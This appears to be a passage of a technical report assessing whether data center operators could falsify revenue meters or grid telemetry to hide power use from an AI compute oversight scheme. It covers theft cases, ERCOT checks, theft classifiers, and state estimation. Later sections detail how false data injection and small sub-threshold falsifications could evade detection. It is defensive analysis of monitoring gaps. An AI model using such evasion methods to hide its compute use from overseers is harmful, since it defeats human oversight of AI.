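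The company replied that inspectors had found nothing wrong in May and July of the same year. It also argued that furnaces run at no more than 80% of their rated capacity and that the board should have based its estimate on the company's actual steel output. The 80% point is fair, but even if the board's energy estimate is cut by a fifth, 29% of the energy is still missing.

In *J.M.D. Alloys Ltd. v. Bihar State Electricity Board* (Mathur, 2003), India's Supreme Court let the board's finding stand for billing purposes but refused to let the board triple the fuel surcharge. The courts considered only whether the board's chief engineer had decided reasonably on the material in front of him. The company never faced a criminal trial.

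The same court reached the opposite result for another steel company on August 12, 2026. Himadri Steel, in Jharkhand, had a 3,000 kVA contract. Inspectors visited its metering cubicle in September 2017, about three months after a utility team repaired explosion damage there. They reported that someone could reach the instrument transformers without disturbing the seal, but also that the seals were intact. The utility disconnected the plant the next day and then billed it 32.4 million rupees.

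Kumar (2026), in *Himadri Steel Pvt. Ltd. v. Jharkhand Urja Vikas Nigam Limited*, found no evidence of theft and wrote that "suspicion, no matter how strong, cannot take the place of strict proof". The inspectors had seized nothing. They could point to an opportunity for tampering but, unlike the Bihar board, had no measurement of missing energy that satisfied the court.

Other industrial cases are smaller or less certain. A Delhi factory owner was sentenced to two years in prison and a penalty of 13.2 million rupees for stealing 103 kW, according to The Hindu. Odisha TV's *Steel company manager arrested for power theft* reports that a routine check at a 2,778 kW steel plant found both the inner and outer meter seals tampered with, which led to an arrest and a penalty bill of 7.5 million rupees. Brasil de Fato reports that inspectors on a routine visit to an ethanol plant in Goiás, Brazil,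 noticed altered metering, though this is so far an allegation. T&D India's *AEML raids industrial units, detects major electricity theft* (2022) reports that the Mumbai utility found a mismatch between its feeder data and its bills, and raided two industrial units where it says it found thefts worth 5 million rupees.

Of the cases in which these authorities give an amount of energy, the largest involves no false reading. Ukraine's Office of the Attorney General's *The scheme of illegal acquisition of electricity* alleges that an industrial company took over 82,000 MWh, worth 168 million hryvnias, without paying. The company bought through a supplier it controlled, and the supplier bought no power to cover the company's use. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, made up the difference, and a manager there allegedly failed on purpose to take the steps the law required. That much energy would run the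 example site for 17 days. Prosecutors can presumably state the amount because the meters recorded it correctly.

### Customers at transmission voltage

Searches of court rulings, government statements and press reports in English, Portuguese and Russian found no proven case in which a customer metered at transmission voltage falsified its reading. The searches were not exhaustive, and press reports rarely mention voltage, so they could easily have missed a case. J.M.D. Alloys is the largest customer with a finding against it that held up in court, and the 33/11 kV substation in the evidence suggests it took power at distribution voltage.

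This absence may mean that falsification at transmission voltage is difficult, or that utilities are poor at detecting it. A bypass is difficult at that voltage. For the other four types, the difficulty depends on locks, passwords and staff, and on how closely the utility watches a customer that pays it tens of millions of dollars a year.

There are also few customers of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 500 customers at transmission voltage and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating. There is about a 61% chance that none of them cheat, so finding no cases there would be unremarkable even with perfect detection. A utility that finds a low reading may also never call it theft. If it can't tell a cut wire from a broken one, it can correct the bill and keep a valuable customer, and the Himadri judgment shows what may happen if it accuses a customer without enough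 evidence.

How much theft utilities miss is hard to estimate. Nagpur Today (2026) reports that inspectors in India found theft at 2,214 of 7,771 connections, or 28%, but they had probably chosen suspicious connections to inspect. Collier and Guha note that real datasets rarely include labelled thefts, so they had to generate artificial ones to test their detection method.

The cases are also a poor guide to theft on the scale that would concern an oversight scheme. The board estimated that the power missing at J.M.D. Alloys averaged a little under 1 MW, about the same as the example site's ordinary measurement error. An operator trying to make a 200 MW data center look like a 150 MW one would have to hide 50 MW, about fifty times as much.

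## Would a utility's cross-checks and theft analytics notice a false reading from a data center?

If a data center's meter had read 20 MW low since the site opened, its interval data would probably pass the utility's routine tests. A backup meter on the same instrument transformers wouldn't reveal the error either. Comparing the meter's readings with a separate measurement at the substation would, but a 2 MW error could stay hidden even then. Researchers' statistical models for finding electricity theft by households would add little at a site like this.

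### Two meters at one site

A check meter is a second meter that a utility uses to test the first, and a backup meter is one that can also replace it for billing. ERCOT's *Section 10* (2025), the metering part of its protocols, requires backup meters only at some polled sites, such as generators. An ordinary utility-read data center is outside this rule, so whether it has a second meter depends on its utility. (If it registered as a Load Resource and chose a polled meter, it would presumably get one, since the rule covers "Resources" in general.)

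Two class 0.2 meters measuring the same signals should agree to within 0.4%, or 0.8 MW at the 200 MW example site. If someone changed one meter's settings to lower its reading by 50 MW, the two would differ by about 50 MW from the next interval. The utility couldn't tell from the difference which meter was wrong, but a technician could test both against a reference standard. For polled meters, ERCOT requires these standards to be traceable to the US national measurement institute and recertified at least once a year.

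Two meters on the same instrument transformers can agree and still both be wrong. If the signal is a quarter too small when it reaches them, both read a quarter low. A failed transformer or a corroded terminal ahead of both meters has the same effect, as does a wrong ratio entered for both meters.

For polled sites, ERCOT covers part of this gap with inspections. The utility must verify the wiring between the transformers and the meters when the site opens and at least every three years afterward. The wiring may not contain splices except at terminal blocks. But a false reading could last up to three years between inspections. ERCOT's operating guide also says that, apart from billing meters, the circuit should contain only load control transducers, which use the same signals to measure the load so it can be controlled. Their readings would therefore be no more independent than a backup meter's.

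A check meter with its own current and voltage transformers would solve most of this, though the utility would have to buy a second set of 138 kV equipment. The comparison would also be less precise, because each set can be off by up to 0.8%, so two untampered sets could differ by 1.6%, or 3.2 MW. If the errors are independent, the usual difference would be nearer 1.3 MW. The utility could record the difference when both sets were new and then look for changes in it.

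Backup meters also affect how quickly a utility has to fix a fault. At a polled site without a backup, the utility has 12 hours to get the metering point working again. With a working backup, it has five business days, and ERCOT uses the backup's readings in the meantime. Billing continues, but until the repair is made there is no second meter to check those readings against.

### Tests on the interval data

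When ERCOT's system contacts a polled meter, it first compares the meter's identifier with a master file, according to *Section 11* (2024) of ERCOT's protocols, which covers data acquisition. A replacement meter with a different identifier would fail this check. ERCOT then runs at least nine tests on the readings.

Five of them flag missing intervals, the wrong number of intervals, data that overlap an earlier collection, too many zeros, and too many intervals with a power outage. These checks would probably catch crude interference. For example, the device in the Zhytomyr mining case, which allegedly stopped a meter from recording, could well have left a run of zeros.

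Two other checks look for implausible values. ERCOT flags an interval if its reading is outside set limits or differs from the previous interval's by more than a set percentage. If the signal to the example site's meter suddenly fell by a quarter, the reading would drop from 50 MWh to 37.5 MWh, a 25% change. Whether ERCOT would flag it depends on a tolerance that the protocols don't give. For an AI data center the tolerance would have to be large, because the end of a training run could easily cause a bigger drop. If the signal had been a quarter too small from the first day, there would be no drop, and the record would show a steady 37.5 MWh per interval, the same as for a correctly metered 150 MW data center.

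The last two tests compare the readings with another figure. ERCOT checks that the energy in the intervals adds up to the change in the meter's running total. At the example site, both should come to 4,800 MWh a day. This test would detect someone altering the interval readings in transit without changing the running total, but it would miss a change to the meter's settings because both figures come from the same meter. ERCOT also compares the primary meter with the backup and check meters where they exist, which is useful within the limits described above.

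ERCOT does none of this for a data center whose meter is read by its utility. The utility validates the data instead, and ERCOT requires it to follow at least the steps in the Uniform Business Practices, an industry standard. ERCOT's protocols exempt interval data from two of the standard's manual checks, one for spikes and one that uses the meter's record of reactive power. The spike exemption hardly matters here, since a spike is a reading that is too high.

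ERCOT's checks on these accounts are administrative. It confirms that the file arrived and that the right utility sent it. It also compares the account with its customer register every day and time-stamps any change to the account's details, which could help an investigator date a suspicious edit. But a false reading in the correct format from the correct utility would pass these checks.

The arrangement makes sense for billing, because the utility knows its own equipment and ERCOT would only be running similar tests on the same figures. But an oversight scheme could not use ERCOT's copy of a data center's load as an independent check on the utility's copy.

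Some of the values in ERCOT's copy may be estimates, which ERCOT uses when the interval data for a day haven't arrived. For large business customers that it doesn't treat as sensitive to weather, it copies the data from the most recent matching day of the week, counting holidays as Sundays. If the example site had doubled its load from 100 MW to 200 MW since that day, the estimate would show half the real consumption until the actual data came in. Anyone using the record as evidence would need to know which values are estimates.

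### An energy balance at the substation

An upstream balance compares the energy that enters part of the network with the energy that customers' meters record leaving it. Unlike the tests above, it uses a measurement that the operator's equipment does not influence. The Bihar board used a substation feeder reading as part of its case against J.M.D. Alloys.

Suppose a substation delivers 400 MW, of which 200 MW goes to the example data center and 200 MW to other customers, and all three flows have revenue-grade metering. If each measurement is off by the worst-case 0.8%, and the errors happen to add up, the disagreement is:

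400 × 0.8% + 200 × 0.8% + 200 × 0.8% = 6.4 MW

Honest meters could therefore disagree by as much as 6.4 MW. If 20 MW is missing, that is three times more than errors can explain, and the utility should investigate. If 2 MW is missing, the balance shows nothing unusual. With independent errors of 0.47% each, the expected disagreement is smaller:

√(1.88² + 0.94² + 0.94²) ≈ 2.3 MW

The 20 MW gap is now almost nine times the expected error, but 2 MW still doesn't stand out.

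The lines and transformers between the measuring points also lose some energy as heat. If they lose 1% of 400 MW, the balance is 4 MW short even without error or theft. The utility can subtract an estimate of the loss, but an estimate accurate to within 25% still adds 1 MW of uncertainty.

The network's layout matters more than its losses. A data center with a dedicated line is easiest to check because the utility can measure the same 200 MW at both ends, and the two readings can disagree by at most 3.2 MW. At a busy transmission substation, much of the power is just passing through. Collier and Guha point out that the lowest-voltage part of the grid is easy to meter because it normally has a single point of entry, while the higher levels are heavily interconnected. If 1,000 MW enters the substation, 600 MW continues to other substations, and the rest leaves in two equal flows, the four measurements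 can disagree by 8 + 4.8 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 16 MW in the worst case. The 20 MW gap would barely stand out, even if the lines had revenue-grade metering. Later parts of the grid's monitoring rely on state estimation, which handles such networks by fitting all their measurements together.

The gap could also come from the other 200 MW, which may consist of tens of thousands of homes and shops. Their meters may be less accurate, and some of their owners may be stealing electricity. If 3% of their consumption goes unrecorded, that accounts for 6 MW. The balance can show that energy is missing from this part of the network, but not which customer it is missing from.

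### Comparing for longer

Some of the disagreement in a balance is random, and comparing over a longer period reduces it. For example, with the 45-second clock error described earlier, a 100 MW rise in the data center's load causes an apparent error of 5 MW for 15 minutes. When the load falls by 100 MW, an equal error appears in the other direction, so the two cancel in a total that covers both changes.

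Suppose errors of this kind scatter each 15-minute comparison by about 4 MW either way. If the errors are independent from one interval to the next, the uncertainty in the average falls to 4 ÷ √96, or about 0.4 MW, over a day's 96 intervals, and to less than 0.1 MW over a month.

Extending the comparison can't remove the constant errors of the instrument transformers, so a 2 MW theft that began when the site opened could stay within the range of ordinary meter error indefinitely.

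A change is much easier to detect. If the balance has shown an unexplained 3 MW for six months and then shows 5 MW, the constant errors cancel and only the random errors affect the comparison. Comparing one day before the change with one day after gives an uncertainty of about 0.6 MW, so a 2 MW step would already be fairly clear. At the illustrative price of $50 per MWh, 2 MW is worth about $880,000 a year, which should be enough to justify sending a technician. A gradual change would be harder to separate from seasonal changes in losses and in other customers' load.

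How the gap changes with load can show whose energy is missing. If the data center's meter records 10% too little, the gap is 20 MW when the site draws 200 MW and 10 MW when it draws 100 MW. If other customers' meters are at fault, the gap follows their load, which typically varies by time of day and season. A bypass that feeds a constant load leaves a constant gap. These patterns help the utility locate the problem but cannot show whether it is deliberate, because a wrong multiplier in the utility's records produces the same 10% shortfall.

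ERCOT calculates a balance too, but for its whole system. In each interval it subtracts the total load, adjusted for estimated losses, from the total generation, and calls the difference unaccounted-for energy. If the system's load is 50,000 MW, for example, a hidden 50 MW is 0.1% of the total, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimated losses would be enough to hide it. According to ERCOT's protocols, the difference can be negative in any interval, meaning that recorded load plus estimated losses exceeded generation, so the errors are not negligible.

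ERCOT then divides the unaccounted-for energy among customers according to their load, multiplied by a weight that depends on their metering. The weight is 0.1 for a transmission-voltage customer with interval data and 1 for a small customer whose use ERCOT estimates from a standard profile. Most of the cost of energy hidden by a data center would therefore fall on the retailers that serve small customers, in amounts too small for any of them to trace, which weakens the incentive to look for it. Whether to calculate an energy balance for a single substation seems to be up to the utility.

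The table compares these checks for the five types of interference. "Yes" for the balance assumes that the missing energy is larger than the expected error and that the utility calculates the balance from its billing figures. A balance calculated from raw meter readings would miss a change made in transit or in the billing records.

| Type of interference | Backup meter on the same transformers | Tests on polled interval data | Balance at the substation |
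|---|---|---|---|
| Power bypasses the meter | No | Perhaps, if the reading drops suddenly | Yes |
| Transformer signals too small | No, if both meters receive them | Perhaps, if the reading drops suddenly | Yes |
| Changed meter settings | Yes, unless both meters have the same change | Perhaps, if the reading drops suddenly | Yes |
| Readings altered in transit | Yes, unless both sets are altered | Yes, if the running total is intact | Yes |
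| Wrong entry in the utility's records | No, if the entry applies to both meters | Unlikely | Yes |

### How theft classifiers work

A theft classifier is a statistical model that scores each customer, or each stretch of a customer's data, by how likely it is to involve theft. It learns from examples labeled as theft or normal. Nearly all classifiers use consumption over time, and some also use voltage, current, power factor, temperature, or the balance at the local transformer.

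The labels in theft-detection studies are the weak point, because few utilities publish confirmed thefts. Many studies use a public dataset from the State Grid Corporation of China, which covers the daily consumption of about 42,000 customers from 2014 to 2016. It marks about 3,600 of them, or 8.5%, as thieves, but some of the "normal" customers may not have been caught. Daily totals also can't show how consumption changed within the day. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is a poor measure when so few customers are marked as thieves, because a model that called every customer in this dataset honest would be about 91.5% accurate. Collier and Guha cite 92.5% as the best accuracy among earlier systems, though not all of these used the Chinese data.

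Other researchers have to simulate theft. Collier and Guha (2025) took hourly readings from Spanish homes and altered some of them using six patterns from earlier work, such as setting readings to zero or reducing them by a fraction. They grouped up to 200 homes under a simulated "parent" meter, which measures everything the group uses. Each hour, their system compares the parent reading with the sum of the homes' readings plus an allowance for losses, typically 2% to 5%. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system runs a small neural network on the last 72 hours of data from every home in the group. This filter was meant to save computing power, and it cut the model's energy use by up to 64%.

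Olowookere, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intelligent Energy Security*, used rules to decide what counted as theft. They labelled a record as anomalous if the imbalance between transformer and meter was too large, the voltage fluctuated too much, the power factor fell below 0.85, or the fault data were inconsistent. About 18% of the records met at least one condition. They then trained four standard models to predict these labels from features that included voltage, power consumption and the imbalance between supply and demand.

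All four models were about 91% accurate, but labeling every record normal would have been about 82% accurate. The best had an ROC-AUC of 0.894, meaning it had an 89.4% chance of ranking a random anomalous record above a random normal one. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies found, was about 0.70. These scores are less impressive than they look because the models were partly relearning the rules that produced the labels. A low power factor also isn't theft. The paper gives identical scores for general theft and bypass detection, so it isn't clear that the second was a separate test. Olowookere and colleagues say that the system still needs validation on real utility data.

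*EnThM* (Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) describes a hierarchical scheme in which a building's network checks its homes, a neighborhood's network checks its buildings, and a control center checks the neighborhoods. Each level calculates upper and lower limits from recent readings and from readings a year earlier, and flags readings outside them. Unlike an energy balance, this method compares each reading with the customer's own past readings rather than with a separate measurement of the same power.

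Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on about 2 million minute-by-minute readings of household consumption, to which they added 500 false values from a dataset of faults and cyberattacks on transmission systems. The test covered only household readings, so it doesn't show how well the higher levels work. In their worked example, the limits are 2.1 and 15.5 amperes, and the method flags a forged reading of 25 amperes. But a thief wants a lower reading, and a home that drew 12 amperes and reported 6 would be within the limits.

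### Most alarms would be false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if theft is rare. Suppose that 1% of customers steal, and that a classifier flags 95% of the thieves (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the honest customers (its specificity). Among 10,000 customers, it flags 95 of the 100 thieves and 495 of the 9,900 honest customers. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are right.

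The same classifier would do much better on the Chinese dataset, where 8.5% of customers are labeled as thieves. There, 64% of its alarms would be right. So a published precision, the share of alarms that are right, is a poor guide to how a model would perform in a population with fewer thieves.

In Collier and Guha's simulations, alarms were less reliable when theft was rarer. For thieves who altered their readings often, and without the parent-meter filter, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.86 when 40% of homes stole electricity, 0.70 at 20% and 0.31 at 5%. The model found about 60% of the thefts each time. These figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 6.5% of honest cases each time, so precision fell because theft was rarer, not because the model got worse. If only 1% of homes stole, the same rates would make about 8% of its alarms correct.

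Adding the parent-meter filter raised precision from 0.31 to 0.42 in the simulation with 5% thieves, but made almost no difference at 40%. This simple physical comparison removes many false alarms when thieves are rare, but it rarely rules anything out when most groups contain a thief.

Banerjee and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.25% and an F1 score of 99.79%, but the two figures can't both be correct for the test set the paper describes. With about 2 million normal readings, a 0.25% false-positive rate would produce about 5,200 false alarms against at most 500 real ones, so at most about 9% of the alarms would be correct. An F1 score of 99.79% would require almost every alarm to be correct.

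An alarm with low precision can still be useful because the utility can follow it up with an independent test. If all 590 flagged customers go through a second test with the same 95% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 78% of the customers who fail both are thieves. The second test has to use new information, because another model trained on the same consumption data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

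### Applying them to a data center

False alarms are a smaller problem for data centers than for households. In the earlier illustration of 500 transmission-voltage customers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating, a classifier with 95% specificity would flag about 25 honest sites, while the expected number of cheating sites is only 0.5. A utility can't visit every home flagged on such weak evidence, but it could probably afford to visit 25 sites that each pay tens of millions of dollars a year.

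The larger problem is that nobody knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity for data centers. The studies above use homes or general smart-grid data, and there is no published set of falsified data center readings to train on. The models also depend on comparing a customer with similar ones. One method that Banerjee and colleagues summarize groups customers with similar consumption and trains a separate classifier for each group. A utility might have only a few large data centers, and they could differ in their chips, cooling and workloads, so they may not form a useful group.

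Comparing a data center with its own history also works poorly. A new site may open one building at a time and double its load within a year, which a method that relies on last year's readings could flag repeatedly. Load also changes as training runs begin and end, operators move work between sites, and some reduce their use when power is expensive. A threshold loose enough to allow for these changes would also let a good deal of theft go undetected. Even with ordinary customers, Olowookere and colleagues found that consumption in the records they labelled anomalous overlapped heavily with normal consumption.

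A constant proportional error is even harder for these methods to detect. If every reading is 25% low, the record has peaks and quiet periods at the same times as the true one, and the same relative swings, so a classifier that uses only the record cannot detect the error. The utility does know how much capacity the operator requested, but a 200 MW site whose meter shows 150 MW is not suspicious, because operators may request capacity well before they need it.

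Physical comparisons don't need data on similar customers or past thefts. The most useful is with a revenue-grade measurement at the utility's end of a line that serves only the data center. This measurement would reveal a hidden 50 MW within an interval or two, and an overseer could interpret it without knowing anything about the site's workload. If the line also serves other customers, the next best option is a check meter with its own instrument transformers, though it can't detect a bypass that begins upstream of it.

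A utility can easily compare the three phases because the meter already measures each one. A large data center probably spreads its load fairly evenly, so a signal that is too small on one phase would look odd next to the other two. The comparison would not detect signals that are too small by the same proportion on all three phases.

The site's own load changes could also serve as a test. If an operator reduces its load by 50 MW for an hour, the upstream measurement should fall by 50 MW plus a small change in losses. A revenue meter that records a quarter too little would show a fall of only 37.5 MW. Constant errors mostly cancel because the test compares changes rather than totals, and even a 0.8% error on a 50 MW change is only 0.4 MW. Other customers' load on the same substation may change by several megawatts in that hour, so the utility would have to repeat the comparison, but the start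 and end of training runs would provide many chances to do so. The test would miss a bypass that feeds a constant load, but the balance of totals would catch it.

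## Is grid-side telemetry harder for the operator to falsify than the revenue meter?

Utilities often also measure a large data center's load through the telemetry their control rooms use to run the grid. Telemetry from the utility's own substations, at the far ends of the lines that feed the data center, would be harder for the operator to falsify than the revenue meter. Telemetry from the data center's own substation may not be, since the operator can own the building, the wiring and some of the sensors. Telemetry from either place is less accurate than revenue metering, so it could reveal a hidden load of 50 MW but probably not one of 2 MW.

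### From the substation to the control room

Telemetry, like billing data, begins with instrument transformers. Either a transducer turns their output into a signal proportional to the power, or a panel meter or protective relay calculates the power digitally. The substation's telemetry unit collects these values, along with alarms and circuit-breaker positions, and sends them to the utility's control room.

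Texas utilities then pass the data to ERCOT over a private network. The telemetry section of ERCOT's operating guide (2026) makes ERCOT responsible for encrypting the data between its own systems and the router it manages at each utility's site. The utility must protect the rest of the route.

Telemetry readings are much more frequent than billing readings. ERCOT's guide mentions transfers every four seconds for the power flowing between its weather zones. At that rate, a control room receives 225 readings in the 15 minutes that a revenue meter records as one figure. Telemetry would therefore show changes in load that the billing record averages out.

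These readings are snapshots, though, whereas the revenue meter counts all the energy, and AI training can change a site's load in less than four seconds. Suppose the load jumps between 100 MW and 200 MW so fast that each reading catches either level at random. The average of 225 readings is then uncertain by 50 ÷ √225, or about 3.3 MW. Over a day's 21,600 readings the uncertainty falls to about 0.3 MW, so comparisons with the revenue meter at a site like this should use at least a day of telemetry.

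Telemetry also has looser accuracy rules. ERCOT's metering guide sets a 0.15% calibration tolerance for settlement metering, but expressly excludes measurements for relaying, control and operation. ERCOT makes the owner of telemetry equipment responsible for calibrating it in line with ERCOT's protocols and "Good Utility Practice".

ERCOT has also limited how far telemetry readings may disagree. Its *Telemetry Standards* (2014) required the utility to keep the sum of the flows into any bus (the point in a substation where lines and loads connect) within 5 MW of zero, or 5% of the largest line's rating if that was greater. Its *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017) set an alarm at the same limit. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2021) covers a revision that moved these standards into the protocols, so the limit may have changed since.

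For a line rated at 400 MVA, or about 400 MW, ERCOT was willing to leave a mismatch of up to 20 MW alone. The revenue metering at the 200 MW example site has an uncertainty of about 0.9 MW. A single telemetry instrument should be much more accurate than the 20 MW limit suggests.

Telemetry is meant to show the control room what is happening now, which affects its value as evidence. An archive of it may contain honest estimates as well as measurements. If a bad reading upsets ERCOT's analysis of the network, the utility has ten minutes to correct or replace it. After that, the two agree on a best guess over the phone and the utility enters it by hand. Boddeti, Obadina and colleagues (2011), who worked at ERCOT, also describe pseudo-measurements that replace lost telemetry. ERCOT requires a quality code with each value, which should help an overseer tell estimates from measurements if the archive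 keeps the codes.

The guide's telemetry section doesn't say how long old values must be kept. A technician can check a revenue meter's stored readings weeks later, but a transducer doesn't store its readings. An oversight scheme that relied on telemetry would have to arrange in advance to archive the values.

Every month, ERCOT adds up the real-time telemetry of market participants that supply power or grid services and checks the total against settlement meters. This check doesn't cover a data center that only buys power, so its utility could hold a false billing record and a correct telemetry record for years without anyone comparing them.

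### Who owns the telemetry equipment

In Houston, a customer that takes power at 138 kV owns its substation, and CenterPoint Energy requires a CenterPoint telemetry unit in every new substation. Older substations without telemetry need a unit only when their layout changes significantly or ERCOT asks for one, so some large customers may not have one yet. The unit is in a locked cabinet in the customer's control building. CenterPoint controls access, provides the radio, fiber or leased line that carries the data, and gets an alarm when someone opens the cabinet door.

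The customer supplies most of what feeds the telemetry unit, including the transducers or electronic panel meters, cabling, terminal blocks and power supply, and its contractor connects the unit to the substation's panels. CenterPoint then calibrates and checks the installation. It also maintains the telemetry unit and the transducers, unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer. The specification requires test switches for the transducers and mentions accuracy checks, but gives no frequency for them.

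Panel meters may have less protection. The specification doesn't list them with the equipment that CenterPoint maintains, and it lets the customer connect directly to panel meters and relays whose settings the utility doesn't manage. An operator may therefore control the settings of a device that feeds the utility's telemetry. The cabinet's door alarm wouldn't detect changes to that device or to the wiring ahead of the cabinet. By contrast, the utility owns the whole revenue metering chain, apart from the exceptions described earlier.

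At new 138 kV substations in Houston, then, the operator has at least as much access to the telemetry circuit as to the revenue meter's circuit. An operator who falsified one record would have to falsify the other to make them agree. That takes more work and gives a technician two chances to notice, but the equipment for both may be in the same room.

The two records are also less independent if they share instrument transformers. A load control transducer on the metering circuit is no more independent than a backup meter. Telemetry from a protective relay comes from a different circuit, at least at polled sites. It is probably less accurate at ordinary load, because relay transformers have to perform well during faults, when the current is many times higher. Under CenterPoint's specification, a companion document determines which transformers are used for telemetry, and CenterPoint's engineers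 decide if that document doesn't cover the case. To find out which arrangement a site has, an overseer would need the substation's wiring diagram, which the customer must submit to the utility.

Some telemetry comes from the operator's own control system. CenterPoint doesn't require one of its units inside a power plant or battery site. Instead, the customer's system sends the figures to a CenterPoint unit in a neighboring utility substation. Something similar applies to data centers that let ERCOT adjust their load, known as Controllable Load Resources. ERCOT's June slides list real-time telemetry as a requirement for them (ERCOT, 2026), and under the operating guide the data comes through the company that represents the customer in the market. ERCOT's control room shows these figures alongside the utility's, but the operator still reports them.

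An operator can't easily reach the readings taken in the utility's own substations, at the far ends of the lines to the data center. In the "full loop" arrangement in CenterPoint's specification, the transmission line enters the customer's substation and leaves it again, so there are two lines and two far ends. The far-end readings also include power drawn through any bypass that starts between the utility's substation and the data center.

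Houston's rules may not be typical. Texas-New Mexico Power, another utility, has its own *Real-Time Monitoring Data Specification* (2025), which records changes to its telemetry requirements that September. An overseer would have to check who owns the equipment for each utility and possibly for each site.

### How state estimation finds a reading that doesn't fit

A control room receives thousands of readings, and some are always wrong. State estimation is a calculation that finds the condition of the grid that fits all of them best, and then checks how badly each one fits. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual method before showing how to defeat it. It starts from the equation:

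z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that gives what each instrument should read for any x. It is calculated from the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues use, x consists of the voltage angles at the buses, which are differences in the timing of the voltage wave. The power on a line depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends.

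Suppose the readings on the two lines into a bus are 120 MW and 80 MW, and the bus's only customer, a data center, reports 180 MW. The customer's load has to equal the sum of the true line flows, x₁ and x₂, so those two flows can be the unknowns. The three readings should be x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, so H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

The lines bring in 200 MW, so 20 MW is missing and no x fits all three readings. The calculation picks the one that makes the sum of the squared misfits as small as possible:

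x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate instruments. If all three are equally accurate, the best fit spreads the 20 MW discrepancy evenly among them, giving line flows of 113.3 MW and 73.3 MW and a load of 186.7 MW. The residual, z − Hx̂, is then 6.7 MW for each line and −6.7 MW for the customer.

The test for bad data checks whether the residuals are too large to be ordinary error. Suppose each instrument is typically off by 2 MW. Squaring each of the three residuals, dividing by 2² and adding the results gives 33.3. If the errors were random, the total would exceed 6.6 only about 1% of the time, so the test flags the data. (This threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, since there are three readings and two unknowns.) The smallest gap the test would flag is about 9 MW.

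ERCOT's alarm for flows around a bus is cruder. If the larger line is rated at 300 MVA, the limit is 15 MW and the 20 MW gap sets off the alarm. If it is rated at 500 MVA, the limit is 25 MW and the gap does not. When the alarm sounds, ERCOT does not look for theft but asks the utility to correct its telemetry, because a gap like this is normally caused by a faulty instrument.

Neither test can identify which of the three readings is wrong, because the residuals are the same size. If the utility also measures both lines at their far ends, and these readings are again 120 MW and 80 MW (ignoring losses), the best-fit load is 190 MW. The residual is now 10 MW for the customer's reading and 5 MW for each of the four line readings. Early methods, which Liu and colleagues summarize, divide each residual by its expected size, remove the reading with the largest result and repeat the test. Here they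 remove the customer's reading, and the other four fit perfectly.

State estimation can also work without a reading from the customer, since the two line readings alone give a load of 200 MW. But there are then as many readings as unknowns, so the fit is always perfect and an error in either reading would go unnoticed. Engineers call such readings critical measurements.

State estimation calculates load from grid-side telemetry and does not use the revenue meter. If an operator falsified only the revenue meter, the estimate would still be correct, but someone would have to compare it with the bill to notice the discrepancy.

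### False data that passes the test

The test assumes that false readings will disagree with honest ones. Liu and colleagues showed, first in a 2009 report with the same title, that an attacker who controls enough readings can avoid this. If the false amounts a added to the readings have the form a = Hc, for any list of numbers c, the best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

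The false readings have the same residual as the original readings, so if the originals passed the test, the false ones will too. A stricter threshold wouldn't distinguish them.

On the single bus, the true readings are 120, 80 and 200 MW. With c = (−10, −10), the false amounts are −10, −10 and −20, so the readings become 110, 70 and 180. These still add up, but they understate the load by 20 MW. An operator who controls only its own reading can't do this. It would need false amounts of 0, 0 and −20, but the zeros for the two lines force both numbers in c to be zero, which makes the third amount zero too.

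In a larger network, hiding load means falsifying more readings. The bus at the far end of each line now appears to send 10 MW less toward the data center, so for its power to balance, its load must appear 10 MW higher or its generation 10 MW lower. If the utility measures both ends of both lines and the net load at all three buses, hiding 20 MW requires changing seven readings at three substations.

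Liu and colleagues tested the attack in simulations of standard test networks. In the largest, with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to change one chosen quantity by a chosen amount usually had to compromise only 10 meters. That is few for someone who has broken into a utility's control system, but many for a customer with access to one site, because the attack requires specific meters. Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls more meters than the number of readings minus the number of unknowns can always make some change that goes undetected, though it may not be a useful one.

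The attacker also has to know H, which changes often as lines go out of service for maintenance or faults. Normally only the control centers have the current version. In Houston, CenterPoint will share most data from its telemetry unit with the customer on request, but not the power flows on its transmission network. Liu and colleagues also point out that the linear model becomes inaccurate on large systems, which limits the attack, and that experienced control-room staff may notice something odd.

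Others soon studied the defense. According to Liu and colleagues, Bobba and colleagues (2010) calculated the minimum number of meters a utility must protect to prevent the attack. To help detect it, Kosut and colleagues (2010) used knowledge of which grid conditions are likely. Sandberg and colleagues (2010) proposed ways to measure the least effort an undetected attack would take. They also found an attack on a single flow measurement that requires less knowledge of the grid and works with the more accurate nonlinear model, so the limits of the linear model don't fully protect the grid.

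An operator could more simply keep its falsification within the error that the test tolerates. Liu and colleagues call attacks that exploit this tolerance generalized false data injection. On the single bus, the operator could understate its load by up to about 9 MW by falsifying only its own reading. This is far below the 50 MW needed to make a 200 MW site look like a 150 MW one, but about ten times the revenue meter's uncertainty.

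But an operator that owns its substation might control more than its own load reading. At a full-loop substation in Houston, the load reading and the near-end line readings all come through equipment that the operator supplied. Suppose the operator falsifies all three, reporting 110 and 70 MW on the lines and 180 MW of load, while the utility's far-end readings are still 120 and 80 MW. The test still flags the data, with a score of 37.5 against a threshold of 11.3. But the two correct far-end readings now have the largest residuals relative to their expected size. The method that removes the worst reading and tries again would throw out both of them and accept the false load.

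Engineers call such errors interacting bad measurements, and later methods try to identify them as a group. Extra readings also help. If the utility has a second, equally accurate reading at each far end, the same simple method removes the operator's load reading first, then the two false line readings, and keeps the correct ones. At a real far-end substation, the flows on its other lines could provide this check.

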